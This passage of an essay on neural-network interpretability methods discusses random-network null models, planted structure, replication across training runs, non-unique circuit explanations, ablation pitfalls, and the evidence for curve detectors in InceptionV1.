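One check is to compare a trained network with random copies of it, instead of only with guessing. In a test on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies each, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with guessing. For example, if guessing scores 50%, a random network 65% and a trained one 75%, the effect is 25 points over guessing but only 10 over the random network.

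The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible P value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer becomes insignificant if even one copy matches or beats the trained model. The effect also grew in the later layers, as one would expect if BERT had learned something about sentiment. The test also doesn't yet correct for the number of layers tested, which is the problem the salmon study originally illustrated. Correcting for 12 layers would require a P value of about 0.004 and therefore at least 239 random copies.

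The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone predicted location far better than guessing. By the final layers, the trained model beat the partly random one by about 25 standard deviations. That comparison measures what the later layers add; measuring the effect of training as a whole would have required randomising the word vectors too.

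A pattern that also appears in a network with random weights wasn't learned, but it may still be real. It may come from the data, such as the different words in good and bad reviews, or from the architecture, such as the zeros that a ReLU produces. A trained network can also rely on a pattern that training didn't create. If random layers already separate reviews by their words, later layers can learn to use that separation, and testing whether they do requires intervening on the trained network.

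The control can also be too lenient. Noise units that are active less often get a higher selectivity index, so if training only made them active less often, they would look more selective than units in the random network. Comparing units with similar levels of activity would avoid this mistake.

### Planting the answer

A null model shows how often a method finds structure that isn't there. To measure how often the method misses real structure, a researcher has to add known structure to the data. In the astronomy example, the researcher could take noise neurons, raise their responses to the astronomy passages by a known amount, and count how many the search finds.

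If the search compares 40 unrelated passages of each kind and reports every neuron with a difference above 1, it will report almost no noise neurons. It will find nearly all neurons with a planted boost of 2 and half of those with a boost of 1. But if the boost of 2 applies to only a third of the astronomy passages, say those about comets, it will find only about 11% of the neurons. Because the search works badly for neurons that respond to only part of the topic, finding few comet neurons would be weak evidence that few exist.

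An analyst who planted only uniform boosts would have missed this weakness. Planted structure tends to match the method's assumptions, because the same person usually chooses both. For instance, Korznikov and colleagues planted separate directions, so their experiment can't show how an SAE would handle a curve. Planting at least one structure that the method wasn't designed for is therefore worthwhile.

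### Repeating the analysis and getting another answer

If a category belongs to the network, other methods should find it too, and if training reliably produces it, it should also appear in other training runs. Neuron numbers don't correspond across runs, so the analyst has to match neurons by their responses. Suppose the developer retrains the model from three new seeds. Two of the new models have a neuron whose responses correlate strongly with neuron 812's, while the third spreads the same responses over several neurons. Training then seems to produce this distinction reliably, but not always in a single neuron.

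Different runs or methods can agree on an artifact. Guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture whatever the weights, and k-means cuts an evenly spread population at nearly the same place each time. Two methods that both ignore weak activations will also share any error that comes from ignoring them. Disagreement suggests that a result may depend heavily on the researchers' choices. For example, Méloux and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which research groups reached different results from the same brain scans and the same question.

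Sometimes the disagreement can't be resolved, because several explanations pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

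The researchers tested both algorithms by swapping activations, a method that Sutter and colleagues later studied with more flexible maps. They found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and the network, including some for each algorithm. They also looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest could still compute XOR. They found 85 such circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

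Some of that freedom comes from cutoffs. To read a neuron as a logic gate, the analyst has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.2 the neuron computes "or", and with a cutoff of 0.6 it computes "and".

Bigger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. These are also toy networks with very few possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should have to show why.

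Statisticians call a question identifiable if the possible observations would single out one answer. "How much does accuracy fall if this neuron is fixed at its average?" is identifiable, but "Which neuron is responsible for astronomy?" may not be if several groups of neurons could each do the job. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that this lack of a unique answer is the main reason interpretability results are so fragile. They recommend that researchers state exactly what an explanation is supposed to predict, and report a range of explanations when the evidence can't separate them.

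An explanation can be useful without being unique. If two circuits both predict how the model will respond to an edit, an engineer who wants to control the model can use either. Uniqueness matters more to someone who claims to have discovered the model's categories, because another analyst could report different categories on equally good evidence.

### Changing the unit

An analyst can test whether the model uses neuron 812 by fixing it at its average activation and measuring the rise in the model's loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.04 on astronomy passages and by 0.002 on the rest, while doing the same to other neurons with similar activity raises it by about 0.003 on both. Neuron 812 then matters more for astronomy than comparable neurons do.

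The analyst then checks which other passages were affected. Those with the largest rises, around 0.05, are about shipping routes and ocean trenches. The neuron doesn't activate on newly written passages about the lives of astronomers, but it does on sentences about a journey of 40,000 kilometres. The neuron is real and the model uses it, but it responds to very large distances, which are common in astronomy. The wrong label came from the top 20 passages, 19 of which were about astronomy.

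If removing a neuron has no effect, other units may have compensated for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 finding that ablating a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected its network's ability to detect sentiment.

An intervention can also change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron P is 2 on astronomy passages and 0 on others, but no later layer uses it. Neuron Q would affect the output if it were active, but it is always 0. An analyst tests the direction halfway between P and Q by copying its value from an astronomy passage into a passage on another subject. Because the direction weights both neurons equally, this sets both to 1, and Q then changes the output. The direction appears to represent astronomy and control the model's behaviour, but in normal use P represents astronomy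 without affecting the output, and Q is inactive. Checking whether the intervention moves any neuron outside its usual range would reveal the problem, because Q is normally never 1.

### Curve detectors

The curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 are among the most thoroughly tested specialised neurons. One early layer has ten of them, and each responds best to curves facing a particular way. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379.

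The pre-activations of a curve-detecting neuron average about −200 and are positive in only 11% of cases. The images change gradually across the whole range. Those with the highest values contain clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle. Weakly positive ones contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned, and those near zero are mostly straight lines. The most negative ones contain curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. The activations alone would not reveal that these curves suppress the neuron.

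Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. The sample covered the full range of activations, and his categories matched different parts of that range well. The researchers then calculated which parts of an image had contributed to the pre-activation and found that the curved edges were responsible. The strongest examples alone could have suggested a "clock neuron", because many of them were clocks.

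The evidence is least clear for weak activations. Most of the neuron's responses are weak, and many of the images that produce them have no obvious curve. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, so an activation of 500 on one image in 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 50 on one in 100. Clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the weighted total. The researchers think the rest consists of labelling mistakes and misfires on noisy images. They found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, but 45% is a lot to explain that way.

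Drawings provide better evidence because the researcher controls everything in them. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. But tiny changes in a drawing's angle or curvature sometimes altered the response greatly. Rotating natural images gave tuning curves for the whole family of detectors, with one detector's response rising as its neighbour's fell.

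*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from the weights. A curve detector has strong positive connections to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and these connections are arranged along a curve. The neuron therefore responds to small pieces of curve at the points where a larger one would pass. Later neurons that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect if the label is right. Many smaller weights remain unexplained, and the researchers don't rule out a rare second function.

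The most demanding test was to build a replacement. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, using their account of how the original detectors work. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles. A label based on a coincidence in the photographs would be very unlikely to produce a working copy. But the copy was cruder than the original and handled colours and textures poorly.

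None of the seven arguments for curve detectors in *Zoom In* uses a null model. Random filters can also prefer some angles to others, so showing the paper's curve drawings to an untrained network would reveal how much of the detectors' angle preference requires training. The weights partly make up for the missing comparison, because random connections would hardly ever line up along a curve. *Zoom In* also reports curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model that Olah and colleagues had examined carefully, so the detectors are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

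Meeting this standard of evidence takes a lot of time. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They argue that the main function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance, as it was here. But a glance can also mislead, since it would have suggested that neuron 812 was about astronomy.

The curve detectors are also a good example of specialised neurons without sharp boundaries. Their responses fade gradually as a curve turns, and they respond weakly to some straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius. The ten neurons respond to overlapping ranges of directions, spaced an average of 36 degrees apart around a full circle. Two large gaps are partly covered by neurons that respond to curves in two directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same network later revealed more curve detectors between the existing ones.

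In the next layer, even the label "curve" is doubtful for neuron 4a:406. It responds to upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other orientations, and photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the neuron is better described as detecting a tilted circle, but treats the choice between an abstract shape and a physical object as a judgement call.
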